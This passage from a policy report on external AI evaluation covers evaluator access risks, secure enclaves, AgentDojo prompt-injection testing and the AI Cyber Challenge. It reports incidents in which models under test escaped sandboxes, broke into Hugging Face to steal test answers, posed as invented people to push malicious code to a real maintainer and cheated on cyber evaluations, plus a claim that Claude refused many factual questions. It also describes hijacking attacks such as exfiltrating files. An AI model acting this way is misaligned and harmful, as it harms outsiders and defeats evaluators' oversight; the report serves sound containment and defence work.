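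They add "weaponisation", the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result of the other risks. Their matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. A "high" rating means the attack would be much harder without that access. "Medium" means the access helps but isn't the main route, and "low" means it contributes little.

Here is the row for a tester who can read a model's internals but not change them, with some of the controls Hurel and colleagues recommend for each risk.

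| Risk | Rating | What could happen | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | High | Someone copies the weights or the design | Protected hardware, no way to export files, session logs, staff screening |
| Capability reconstruction | Medium | Design details help a rival | Access to each part only for those who need it, ban on collecting data to imitate the model |
| Jailbreak | Medium | Internals show an attacker where to aim | Time limits, agreed rules for disclosing flaws |
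| Weaponisation | Medium | An attacker uses what the internals reveal | Vetting, duty to tell the developer about dangerous abilities within a set number of hours |
| Accidental exposure | High | Someone misconfigures storage and the weights get out | Software that blocks leaks, security training, duty to report incidents |
| Credential compromise | Medium | A thief logs in as the tester | Hardware keys, minimal privileges, a security check before access begins |

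The matrix has no rating for manipulation in this row, which makes sense because the tester can't change anything. It also has none for access persistence, which is harder to understand, because a login that can still read the weights a month after the contract ends looks like a serious problem. Hurel and colleagues themselves write that lingering access amplifies threats at every level.

The ratings are expert judgements, not measured frequencies, and most of the incidents cited to support them didn't happen during evaluations. The incident closest to an evaluation is Meta's release of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, after which the whole model appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. That leak supports the "high" rating for accidental exposure, but it is only one case.

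The other rows show that even black-box access, which only lets a tester send prompts, carries a "high" risk of jailbreaks and a "medium" risk of theft, since a tester who collects enough answers can use them to train an imitation. Permission to change the model's internals is the most dangerous kind of access. Hurel and colleagues therefore recommend handling logins and expiry dates carefully in every evaluation, however shallow. Those precautions cost little compared with protected hardware, and a developer that hasn't taken them has a weak case for refusing access on security grounds.

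### Protecting the test from the developer

The RUSI matrix covers harm that evaluators could do to developers, but developers can also harm evaluators by copying their tests. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, argue that an effective outside evaluation must protect both sides, and that current methods protect evaluators least. A developer that receives the prompts on its servers can promise not to record them. Google says it has long used such promises along with contracts, but the evaluator cannot check whether the developer keeps its promise.

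A secure enclave replaces part of that promise with hardware. It is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. Through a process called attestation, it can also produce a signed record of the software it is running, so people elsewhere can check the software before sending in anything secret.

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

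1. Anthropic put a model on its own server, and UK AISI put test questions on a separate server. Each also supplied a fake version of its material in the same format.
2. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using only the fake versions, and submitted it with rules about what could go in, what could come out and how the code could run.
3. Anthropic and UK AISI separately reviewed the code and the rules, then signed them. Either could also check the enclave's attestation.
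4. The servers sent the real model and questions in encrypted form to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, which used an Nvidia H100 chip. The enclave ran the code, gave the results to the researcher and shut down, leaving nothing behind.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. People spent about 27 minutes agreeing on what to run, and moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds.

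The approval process is quick for a single test of fixed questions, but red teamers keep changing their approach. If every change to the code needed the same approval, 20 changes would take about nine hours of joint calls. Trask and colleagues name the approval process, not the computing, as the main thing to improve. Participants also found the technical detail hard to follow and wanted something as simple as the padlock icon in a web browser.

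But the trial involved no real secrets. The model treated as confidential was GPT-2, an old model anyone can download, and the test treated as confidential was five rows of a public biology dataset. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide. So the trial showed that two organisations could agree on a procedure and carry it out, but not that either would trust the procedure with anything valuable.

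An enclave also requires both sides to trust the hardware, services and people it depends on. In the trial, they relied on the chips and on attestation services run by Microsoft and Nvidia. Researchers have broken earlier enclaves through side channels, such as the time a calculation takes, and a large model spread over many chips would give an attacker more signals to watch. Human reviewers could also mistakenly approve code that copies the questions into the results, and the enclave would then release them.

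The American government's CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026 to study evaluations in which the data, the model or the test must stay confidential for commercial, privacy or national security reasons. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes this as research that will inform voluntary standards, so it isn't evidence that CAISI runs its own tests in enclaves.

Five months later, two evaluators used enclaves with material that really was confidential. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see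 the prompts or answers. OpenMined acknowledges in the same post that the 2024 trial had not reached this milestone.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) suggest in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the method could be particularly useful for cybersecurity and for tests by government bodies. It would work well for a secret list of hacking questions, but a simulated network would be harder because every machine the agent attacks would also have to be inside the protected system. Flash-Lite was a small model from an older generation, so Google risked less than it would with its best unreleased model.

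Complete secrecy would also prevent the developer from fixing the problems found in testing. An evaluator could keep a test secret until scoring is over, then report the important failures to the developer.

#### Going to the developer instead

Evaluators can also work on the developer's premises. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use precautions such as document rooms, escorts and background checks. Because the weights never leave the building, working on site suits white-box testing, in which evaluators need to explore a model's internals and can't write all their code in advance.

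On-site testing does little to keep test questions secret, however. If evaluators type their questions into the developer's computers, the developer can record them unless the evaluators use an enclave there. Travel and supervision also make it hard to repeat visits for every new version of a model. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine scrutiny will need technical systems that scale, along with simpler bureaucracy. For now, it probably makes sense for evaluators to study internals on site with questions they are willing to expose, and to save their best secret questions for an enclave.

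### Protecting everyone else from the model

The matrix that Hurel and colleagues published in May 2026 concentrates on what people might do, although they mention that a model might misbehave without any human attacker. By the end of July, OpenAI and UK AISI were both investigating tests in which the model itself had carried out an attack.

#### OpenAI's test and Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests whether a model can write working attacks on known software flaws. Researchers described it in a paper on 11 May 2026, according to a timeline by the software developer Willison. OpenAI ran it internally on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, with their refusals reduced and without the filters that block hacking on its public products. The models were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they reached the internet, broke into the systems of Hugging Face,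 a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took the test's solutions from its database.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI came forward publicly on 21 July. Its own security team had also spotted unusual activity, but by the time the two companies were in contact, Hugging Face had already started containing the damage and reconstructing events with open-source models of its own. OpenAI's July report doesn't give the date of that contact, so it doesn't show how quickly OpenAI warned Hugging Face.

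Other outsiders were affected. On 28 July, OpenAI added that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other tests. It said it was telling the services' owners directly and had seen no sign of wider damage. Axios reported the next day that one affected party was a customer of the computing company Modal. Modal's chief technology officer said the company's own platform had not been compromised. Hugging Face reported that the attack reached only a limited set of its customers' assets.

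OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. It tightened the controls on its research systems and accepted that this would slow research. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of events. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings. The plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes stricter network protections, regular automated security tests and monitoring of models' chains of thought.

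The same report concludes that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. Evaluators have a good reason to switch off a filter that makes a model refuse, since refusals would lower the score. But a monitor that stops the run when it detects activity outside the test wouldn't lower a legitimate score.

#### UK AISI's test and a real software project

UK AISI's incident was different because the agents didn't have to escape: the institute had deliberately given them internet access, to match what a human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters. Both were common practice. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran seven models through two simulated networks in 122 runs, and in ten of them agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations.

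Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth, and Sol in one of 35. The other five models stayed in bounds in a combined 44 runs. These rates are rough, partly because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and account details that later agents found and used.

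In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Posing as several invented people, it pressed the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent real people messages, some with harmful attachments. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model had mistaken two unconnected developers for legitimate targets.

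AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, in the sense that none of the serious attacks worked. People still had to deal with false identities and malicious files in an experiment they had not agreed to join. AISI acknowledges that harm was sometimes narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

The activity began on 25 July, and a general security alert revealed it on the morning of 28 July, so an agent could have been active for up to three days before AISI knew. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. Before publishing its report in August, AISI told GitHub, worked with it to notify the users the agents had contacted, and got in touch with other affected parties. It also planned an outside review by METR.

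AISI had already seen warning signs. In April, it described an agent in one of its isolated test environments that had worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity. On 21 July, four days before the incident began, AISI reported cheating in all its evaluations of cyber ability. It admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough.

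#### What evaluators changed

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and made three changes before it resumed most of its work around 1 October. Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. Monitors watch the runs live and can flag or block an action. Designers must assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and must limit in advance what it could do. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) adds that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work. iTnews reports that the institute also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour.

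AISI is also adding checks that each task is solvable. In some of the July runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. That probably encouraged the attacks but doesn't fully explain them, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed.

It would be unwise for evaluators to rely on telling the model to leave real people alone when a network control can enforce the same limit. Nobody had told the agents in July not to target outsiders. In later experiments, AISI replayed the attack on the software project and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate didn't fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out. An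 explicit ban might do better, since those experiments told the model who the target was but didn't forbid the attack.

Containment also has to work on nearly every run. If an agent goes out of bounds in only 1% of runs, the chance that it does so at least once in 122 independent runs is 1 − 0.99¹²², or about 71%. Evaluators need many runs to get a reliable score, and each one is another chance for an accident. A safer way to study this behaviour is to simulate the outsiders as well. AISI did so in September, without affecting real software maintainers, and found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

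Tighter controls can make a model look weaker than it is, even if evaluators let it access approved sites, as CAISI does. Evaluators should accept this error and report the restrictions with the score, because looser controls would put people at risk without their consent.

#### Who has to be told?

Most written rules on notification wouldn't have helped Hugging Face or the maintainer. The contract terms that Hurel and colleagues recommend cover reports between evaluators and developers, the parties to the contract. OpenAI was both evaluator and developer because it was testing its own models, so those terms wouldn't have covered a report to the victim.

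American legislators responded quickly but left the same gap. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the Hugging Face break-in as an example of the danger. The bill would make large developers report certain serious incidents, including loss of control, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that this applies only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a structured test, so the rule would not have covered it. The draft was dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the break-in, which may explain the gap.

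Exempting tests from incident reporting makes sense when the danger stays inside the test. Evaluators provoke bad behaviour deliberately, and a duty to report every instance would overwhelm the regulator and discourage hard tests. But the exemption should end once a model has reached someone else's system, because the victim needs to know immediately, whatever the purpose of the test, in order to change passwords and look for damage. The public account can wait until the owners of any vulnerable software have fixed it.

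## How does academic research become a test that companies and governments use?

Academic research becomes a routine test when someone pays for work that publishing a paper doesn't require, such as fixing bugs, making the test run on other people's computers and updating it as models improve. Government staff did some of that work for AgentDojo, a university test of agent hijacking that researchers still use. The systems that teams built for the US government's AI Cyber Challenge had far more funding, but outsiders could barely use them six months after the final.

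### From a published attack to routine use

A security test starts with a threat model, which sets out what an attacker wants and can control. In agent hijacking, the attacker can write an email that the agent will read, but they can't change the user's instructions. Researchers then build a prototype to show that the attack works, and a reproducible harness that others can run to get comparable results. Validation means checking that the scores measure what they appear to measure. A company or government adopts the test when it uses the results in its own decisions, and from then on somebody has to keep the test up to date.

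Funding differs a lot between projects, but a typical pattern looks like this.

| Step | Who usually pays | Why projects stall |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Universities, research grants | Real attacks are secret, so the imagined attacker is unrealistic |
| Prototype | Universities, research grants | Researchers lack access to models or money to run them |
| Reproducible harness | Research grants, government institutes | The software works only on one team's set-up |
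| Validation | Government institutes, other researchers | Checking someone else's test earns little credit |
| Adoption | Companies, governments | Running the test is nobody's job |
| Upkeep | Foundations, companies, government institutes | The money ends with the project |

### AgentDojo

Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that agent hijacking worked on real applications. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues at the Swiss university ETH Zurich turned the attack into a standard test called *AgentDojo*. It had 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases, set in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace.

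Each case pairs a user's job with an attacker's job. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of unread emails, while an attacker tries to get the user's calendar sent to an outside server. When the agent stops, a program checks the simulated accounts for changes such as a sent email or a money transfer, so no second language model has to judge the result. AgentDojo also gives the agent the attacker's job as an ordinary request, because an agent that can't do the job at all would otherwise look secure.

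The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, took up the test within about seven months. Its staff spent several days improving it, according to CAISI's *Technical Blog*. They fixed bugs, let it run many cases at once and connected AgentDojo to Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. They also added new attacks, which often succeeded. In one, the agent downloads and runs a program from an untrusted address on a simulated Linux computer. In others, it sends all the user's cloud files to a stranger, or emails a personalised phishing link to everyone the user is due to meet.

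That agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's existing attacks. The strongest of those worked 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model using a random selection of the office tasks, and tested them on others they had held out. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time. The model was the same throughout, so the 11% reflected the age of the attacks more than the security of the agent. The new attacks also succeeded in the bank, travel and Slack settings, which the testers hadn't designed them for.

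CAISI also repeated five of the attacker's tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed (1 − 0.43²⁵ ≈ 1), so some attacks must fail nearly every time. The average doesn't show this, so CAISI recommends looking at each task separately. Running a malicious script was both easy to achieve and very harmful, while large-scale data theft succeeded less often but would still do serious damage.

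The U.S. AI Safety Institute published its version for anyone to use. *AgentDojo-Inspect* records that the new data-theft tasks and most of the bug fixes were also added to the ETH Zurich original, so researchers who used only the original benefited too.

AgentDojo has remained in use. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* reports that it offered more than 900 combinations of user and attacker tasks by June 2026. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) used it to test 13 models from six providers and study whether comparisons between models hold up when the test conditions change. The work also reached policymakers when CAISI cited its own hijacking research in a January request for information on agent security (Federal Register, 2026). In their summary of the replies, Riggs and colleagues list requests for practical guidance, information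 sharing and standards.

It took about 19 months to get from a university benchmark to a federal consultation. Companies publish few of their internal tests, so it is harder to establish whether any of them has delayed a release because of an AgentDojo score.

### Inspect and the value of shared tools

The main practical benefit of Inspect is that it reduces the number of connections needed between tests and models. If every test needs its own connection to every model, 20 tests and 10 models require 200 connections. With a shared framework such as Inspect, each test and each model connects once to the framework, for a total of 30 connections. The bridge that CAISI's staff built lets anyone who already uses Inspect run AgentDojo without writing new software for each model.

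Inspect Evals packages *AgentDojo* so that a user can install it with one command. The package includes the additions that the US institute made as part of its joint red-teaming exercise with UK AISI. Packaging removes one obstacle to adopting a test, but it doesn't show how many organisations run the test.

A fault in shared software can also distort everyone's results in the same way, so agreement between two institutes is weaker evidence if both used the same faulty code. Evaluators who share Inspect still need to publish the rest of the harness, such as their prompts and computing budgets, along with the score.

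### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, took a much more expensive approach. It ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a government health research agency. Teams built "cyber reasoning systems", which find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The competition tested defensive ability, and DARPA wanted the winning systems to go into use.

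Most of the prize money was public. DARPA (2024) awarded $2 million to each of seven semifinal winners. The top three teams in the August 2025 final received $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Prizes for the two rounds totalled $22.5 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave technical support, and each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final. These credits were worth about a twentieth of the total prize money, but the teams could hardly have competed without the models. Microsoft supplied cloud credits for the semifinal. Microsoft and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry-backed body within the Linux Foundation, advised organisers and teams.

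The organisers used the semifinal to test the competition itself. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) identifies two design problems that the organisers then corrected. In the semifinal, a team had to prove that a software flaw existed before its repair could count, which penalised systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. In the final, the organisers checked each repair against proofs from all the teams. The semifinal teams also had to do a lot of engineering to adapt to each piece of software, so the final used OSS-Fuzz, a Google project with ready-made builds of more than 1,000 open-source programs. Three unscored rounds let everyone look for further problems.

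To avoid contamination, the organisers wrote most of the final's flaws themselves, modelling them on old ones. A proof that a flaw existed earned one or two points, and a repair earned three to six because it saved maintainers more time. Faster answers earned more. The organisers also reduced a team's points if many of its submissions were wrong. The reductions that Zhang and colleagues report fit this formula, where *r* is the share of submissions that were correct:

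multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

The accuracy rule was lenient. A system that was right half the time lost only 6% of its points, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. A volunteer who receives one false report for every true one loses much more than 6% of the reports' benefit. A separate rule deducted up to seven points for wrongly linking findings.

The seven systems ran for about 143 hours and together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). In the semifinal, 37% were found and 25% were repaired. These are combined results, so any single system may not have done as well.

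The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. They repaired 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones, CyberScoop reported. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, which can run from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. But the $152 excludes the cost of building the systems, whereas a bounty helps pay for a human researcher's training and failed attempts.

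#### After the prizes

DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems as open source and offered to help commercialise them, as the winning team explained in *ATLANTIS* (2025). Four teams released their code on the day of the results, and the others were to follow within weeks.

All seven systems were published, but more than half a year later *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found them largely unusable outside the original teams. The code still depended on the competition's cloud service, which the organisers had shut down. Atlantis, the winner, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Each team had built its own tools for tasks such as tracking what it spent on models. Nobody could easily combine one team's bug finder with another's repair tool.

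Chin and colleagues' own table is slightly more encouraging, since three teams had released standalone versions and a fourth had published a guide to running its system locally. The researchers were also promoting their own remedy, which may have given them a reason to overstate the problem. But most of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team that built Atlantis, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate that system's faults.

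The remedy, OSS-CRS, is a framework that runs these systems on ordinary local machines and caps the cost of each one. Without a cap, a single run can cost more than $1,000 an hour. Chin and colleagues moved Atlantis to the framework and found ten previously unknown flaws in eight open-source projects, three of them severe.

OSS-CRS moved to OpenSSF in April 2026, as Diecks (2026) announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*. OpenSSF has since reported that the winning team used OSS-CRS to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, including PHP, the programming language behind many websites. FuzzingBrain, another finalist's system, has also moved to OpenSSF. Guests on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* described finding bugs in the Linux kernel and in CUPS, a printing system.

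The runner-up, the security company Trail of Bits, instead helped OpenAI found Patch the Planet in June 2026. The program pays researchers to help maintainers fix flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* reports that more than 30 projects have signed up. One is curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, which had closed its bug bounty after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. Maintainers evidently want help with repairs more than longer lists of possible flaws. The repairs also need checking. After reviewing 630 AI-written patches by hand, the OSS-CRS team concluded that a human should stay involved.

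People have used the competition's technology, but most of the evidence comes from the teams and their partners, and it counts flaws found rather than outside organisations running the systems. DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for teams that could show their technology at work in critical infrastructure. They might have caught the problem earlier and more cheaply by having an unrelated group try to install each system on a new machine and reproduce one result before the team received its last payment.

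### What experts asked for in 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, Nichols and colleagues reported on a workshop organised by Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, with the research institute RAND and the security company Palo Alto Networks. Among other things, they recommended a coalition to standardise tests of what AI models can do in a cyberattack. They argued that even a company with a perfect test protects only its own systems, while attackers can use models that nobody has tested properly. They compared equal access to such tests with free antivirus software, which also benefits people who don't install it because it slows the spread of viruses.

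Participants also wanted a realistic environment that any developer could use to test agents. It might simulate a company network, a cloud server, a phone or part of an electricity grid. Some of these are difficult to build. For example, accurate models of grid control systems are hard to obtain.

Governments have acted on part of this. When CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, they used the same two tests. But this was cooperation between two governments, not a coalition that any developer could join. Zero Energy has much of the realism the workshop asked for, but not the shared access, because UK AISI runs it in-house. Nichols and colleagues left open who should do security work that is essential but hard to sell. Maintaining a free test environment is a good example of such work.

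The 2026 agenda by Gekker and colleagues ranks its recommendations. Fourteen workshop participants rated the importance of possible projects, seven other experts rated the effort required, and researchers counted existing work. They then calculated:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Three of the priorities bear directly on testing.

| | Importance | Cost-effectiveness | What it involves |
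|---|---|---|---|
| Public-private partnerships | 38.50 (6th) | 0.17 (outside the top ten) | Secure sites, shared funding, government red teams |
| Auditing protocols | 36.83 (7th) | 1.74 (missing from the main list) | Repeatable checks of a company's security, and studies of whether the checks work |
| Red-teaming specifications | 18.00 (outside the top ten) | 1.27 (2nd) | Minimum skills, budgets and permissions for testers who imitate a hostile state |

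The appendix scores auditing as more cost-effective than red-teaming specifications, and its text puts auditing in the top ten on both measures, but the main list of cost-effective priorities omits it. Based on the appendix's figures, auditing should be second on that list and red-teaming specifications third. Auditing is nearly as important as partnerships and about ten times as cost-effective, so it has the strongest case of the three for early funding, even allowing for the fact that some of the agenda's authors work for a company that sells audits.

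Small differences in these rankings mean little. The researchers converted ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. If all 14 participants rated a project and one changed a 4 to a 5, the project's average would rise by 90/14, or 6.4 points. Partnerships and auditing are less than 2 points apart, and the first and tenth priorities are less than 14 points apart. Experts also disagreed more than usual about the importance of red-teaming specifications.

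The partnerships in the agenda are mainly meant to stop hostile states from stealing models. Gekker and colleagues estimate that protection against the strongest states would take at least five years and need government help. One of their proposals is for government hackers to attack a company's defences, which is different from testing whether its model will help a criminal.

Progress on the other two has been uneven. Leading developers promised in September to hire outside auditors, but without a common procedure, two auditors could check different things and both report success. The agenda calls for research into whether different assessors reach the same conclusions and whether companies that score well have fewer security incidents. Those studies would be worth starting before the audits become routine.

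For red teaming, the agenda suggests deadlines, such as two weeks to fix an urgent flaw, followed by a retest. UK AISI and OpenAI already worked in repeated rounds of attack and repair in 2025. But no public specification seems to set the team size, budget and permissions for a test against a state-level attacker. The agenda ranks incident response plans third for cost-effectiveness. In October the US testing centre published ten practices for handling incidents during tests, though the July break-ins are a more likely reason for this than the agenda.

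### Access, credit and classification

Academics can do a lot with ordinary access to models. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* tested 13 models, all through OpenRouter, a commercial service that connects customers to many developers. That service couldn't have provided an unreleased model or one without safeguards. Developers also restrict some specialised models. For example, OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber only to verified defenders. Cost is another barrier. In the AI Cyber Challenge final, each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for models. Few university groups could spend that much on a single experiment.

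Donated credits help university researchers pay for testing, but don't give them access to restricted models. For those models, a university can write the test and let a government institute run it. CAISI and UK AISI did this with Carnegie Mellon's ExploitBench, which they ran on American models with system-level safeguards off. The arrangement works better if the institute sends back transcripts as well as scores, because the test's designers need to see why a model failed.

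Academic careers also discourage maintenance, because researchers can publish a paper on a new benchmark but may have nothing to publish after a year spent fixing an old one. CAISI needed only days to make AgentDojo more useful, which suggests that a small amount of paid maintenance can improve a benchmark considerably. Funders could hold back part of each grant to pay for maintenance after publication.

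Companies pay for some software maintenance. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has described new grants through the Linux Foundation, on top of multimillion-dollar commitments by AWS, Google and Microsoft. But that money helps maintainers of ordinary open-source software deal with flaws that AI finds, and doesn't fund the maintenance of tests of AI.

An agency can take a public test into a secure facility, but classification may prevent the university that wrote it from ever learning that the scoring was wrong or that a real attacker would behave differently. Even unclassified government projects can delay the release of research. Zhang and colleagues plan to release all their data on the AI Cyber Challenge, but when they can release some of it depends on DARPA.

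An agency that knows of a secret attack could partly solve this problem by writing a harmless public task that requires the same skills, much as the competition's organisers invented new flaws based on old ones. A task that resembled the attack too closely would reveal it. CAISI set a good example for less sensitive work when it published its improvements to the AgentDojo test and explained how it had measured the attacks.

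### Tests that models outgrow

CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, measures whether an AI agent can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in 188 open-source projects. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%. By 8 August the best score was 93.2%, and on 26 August TrendAI (2026), a security business, announced 97%. In nine weeks, the number of flaws that the best system failed to reproduce fell from about 217 to about 45. TrendAI combined seven models from four developers, so the scores don't measure any one model's progress. But they are now so high that CyberGym has little room to distinguish the best systems.

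Academic research is slow by comparison. Anita Nikolich of the University of Illinois spoke on why researchers need to shorten their cycles at an April 2026 meeting on AI security requested by the National Science Foundation, according to the programme for the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026). Faster publication would help, but a test also lasts longer if others can change its parts without starting again. AgentDojo was designed as a live benchmark, and CAISI made it much harder for Claude by replacing the attacks while keeping most of the rest.

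Researchers can also make the tasks more demanding. *StepGuard* (2026) uses both AgentDojo and a newer test, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks in settings such as shopping and software development. Some of the outside text in AgentDyn contains helpful instructions that the agent needs. An agent that ignores every instruction it finds would resist hijacking but fail at its work, so AgentDyn can expose a defence that blocks too much to be useful.

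When models pass a test every time, evaluators can still compare how much time and money they needed. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had identical pass rates on Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra's median successful attack took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra cost less, so an attacker with a fixed budget could afford about two and a half times as many attempts with it.

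## Who should run the tests?

No existing organisation has the independence, skill and staff to run all the tests. Developers have the most skill and the fullest access, and government institutes know the most about real attackers. Private evaluators can compare several companies, but they mostly work on terms those companies set. It therefore makes sense to divide the work among them. It is harder to stop developers from choosing and paying the people who check them, and that change has barely begun.

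### Five candidates

These are rough judgements, and individual organisations vary a lot.

| | Developers | Government institutes | Private evaluators | Universities | Consortia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Weak | Free of developers' money, exposed to politics | Mixed, since many need developers' money or goodwill | Fairly strong, apart from donated computing | Depends on the members |
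| Skill | High | High in the best institutes | High in narrow fields | High in methods | Can combine members' skills |
| Access | Full | Deep, if the developer agrees | Usually shallow, sometimes deep | Mostly public models | Usually shallow |
| Threat knowledge | Misuse of their own products | Secret intelligence | Specialist | Published attacks | Whatever members can share |
| Capacity | Highest | Moderate to low | Low | Low | Can pool money and staff |
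| Accountability | To boards, customers and courts | To ministers and legislators | Mainly to their reputations | To other researchers | Unclear unless one member takes charge |

Developers will always do much of the testing, because they have the model first and can change it. But a company that tests its own model also decides how bad a flaw must be to delay a release. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage wrote with 47 colleagues, cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting manufacturers certify their own products.

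In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, then published the results. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with misuse. OpenAI reported that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy.

A rival has skills that few outsiders can match and a motive to find flaws. But each company knew the other was writing a report about it, which gave both a reason to be gentle. Both also gain if legislators believe the industry can check itself. And the exercise came too late to stop a bad release. Brundage and colleagues count it among several promising early-stage developments.

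Government institutes are best suited to run any test that uses secret intelligence about attackers. Brundage and colleagues report that UK AISI also has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, but they argue against relying mainly on governments, which struggle to retain specialists and keep up with the industry. They also don't want one institution to hold most of the power over AI oversight. White House officials stopped CAISI's public reports with a single instruction in June 2026, which supports this concern. An institute without the legal power to require testing also needs the developer's consent, and Anthropic declined to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI.

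METR shows both the promise and the limits of private evaluators. In 2026 it carried out a risk assessment involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. These competitors would be unlikely to show each other as much as they showed METR. But METR's chief executive has said it is struggling to hire enough researchers.

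METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was also small. Two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents because there was so much material, although they thought the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

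Universities have written some of the best tests, including AgentDojo and ExploitBench, but they can seldom run them on unreleased models. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that the private sector has nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. Those who stay in academia often need a company's computers, which affects what they choose to study. Universities are therefore better placed to design tests and criticise other people's methods than to examine every new model.

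Consortia have so far done more to write rules than to run tests. Eight organisations, including METR, RAND and SecureBio, formed the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025, and its first standard covers evaluators' independence, access and transparency. A consortium can also combine skills, as when AVERI tested a Google model with prompts from MLCommons. But when organisations share the work, nobody may take responsibility for a mistake. Brundage and colleagues propose making one lead auditor responsible for the whole job, however many subcontractors take part.

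### What an audit covers

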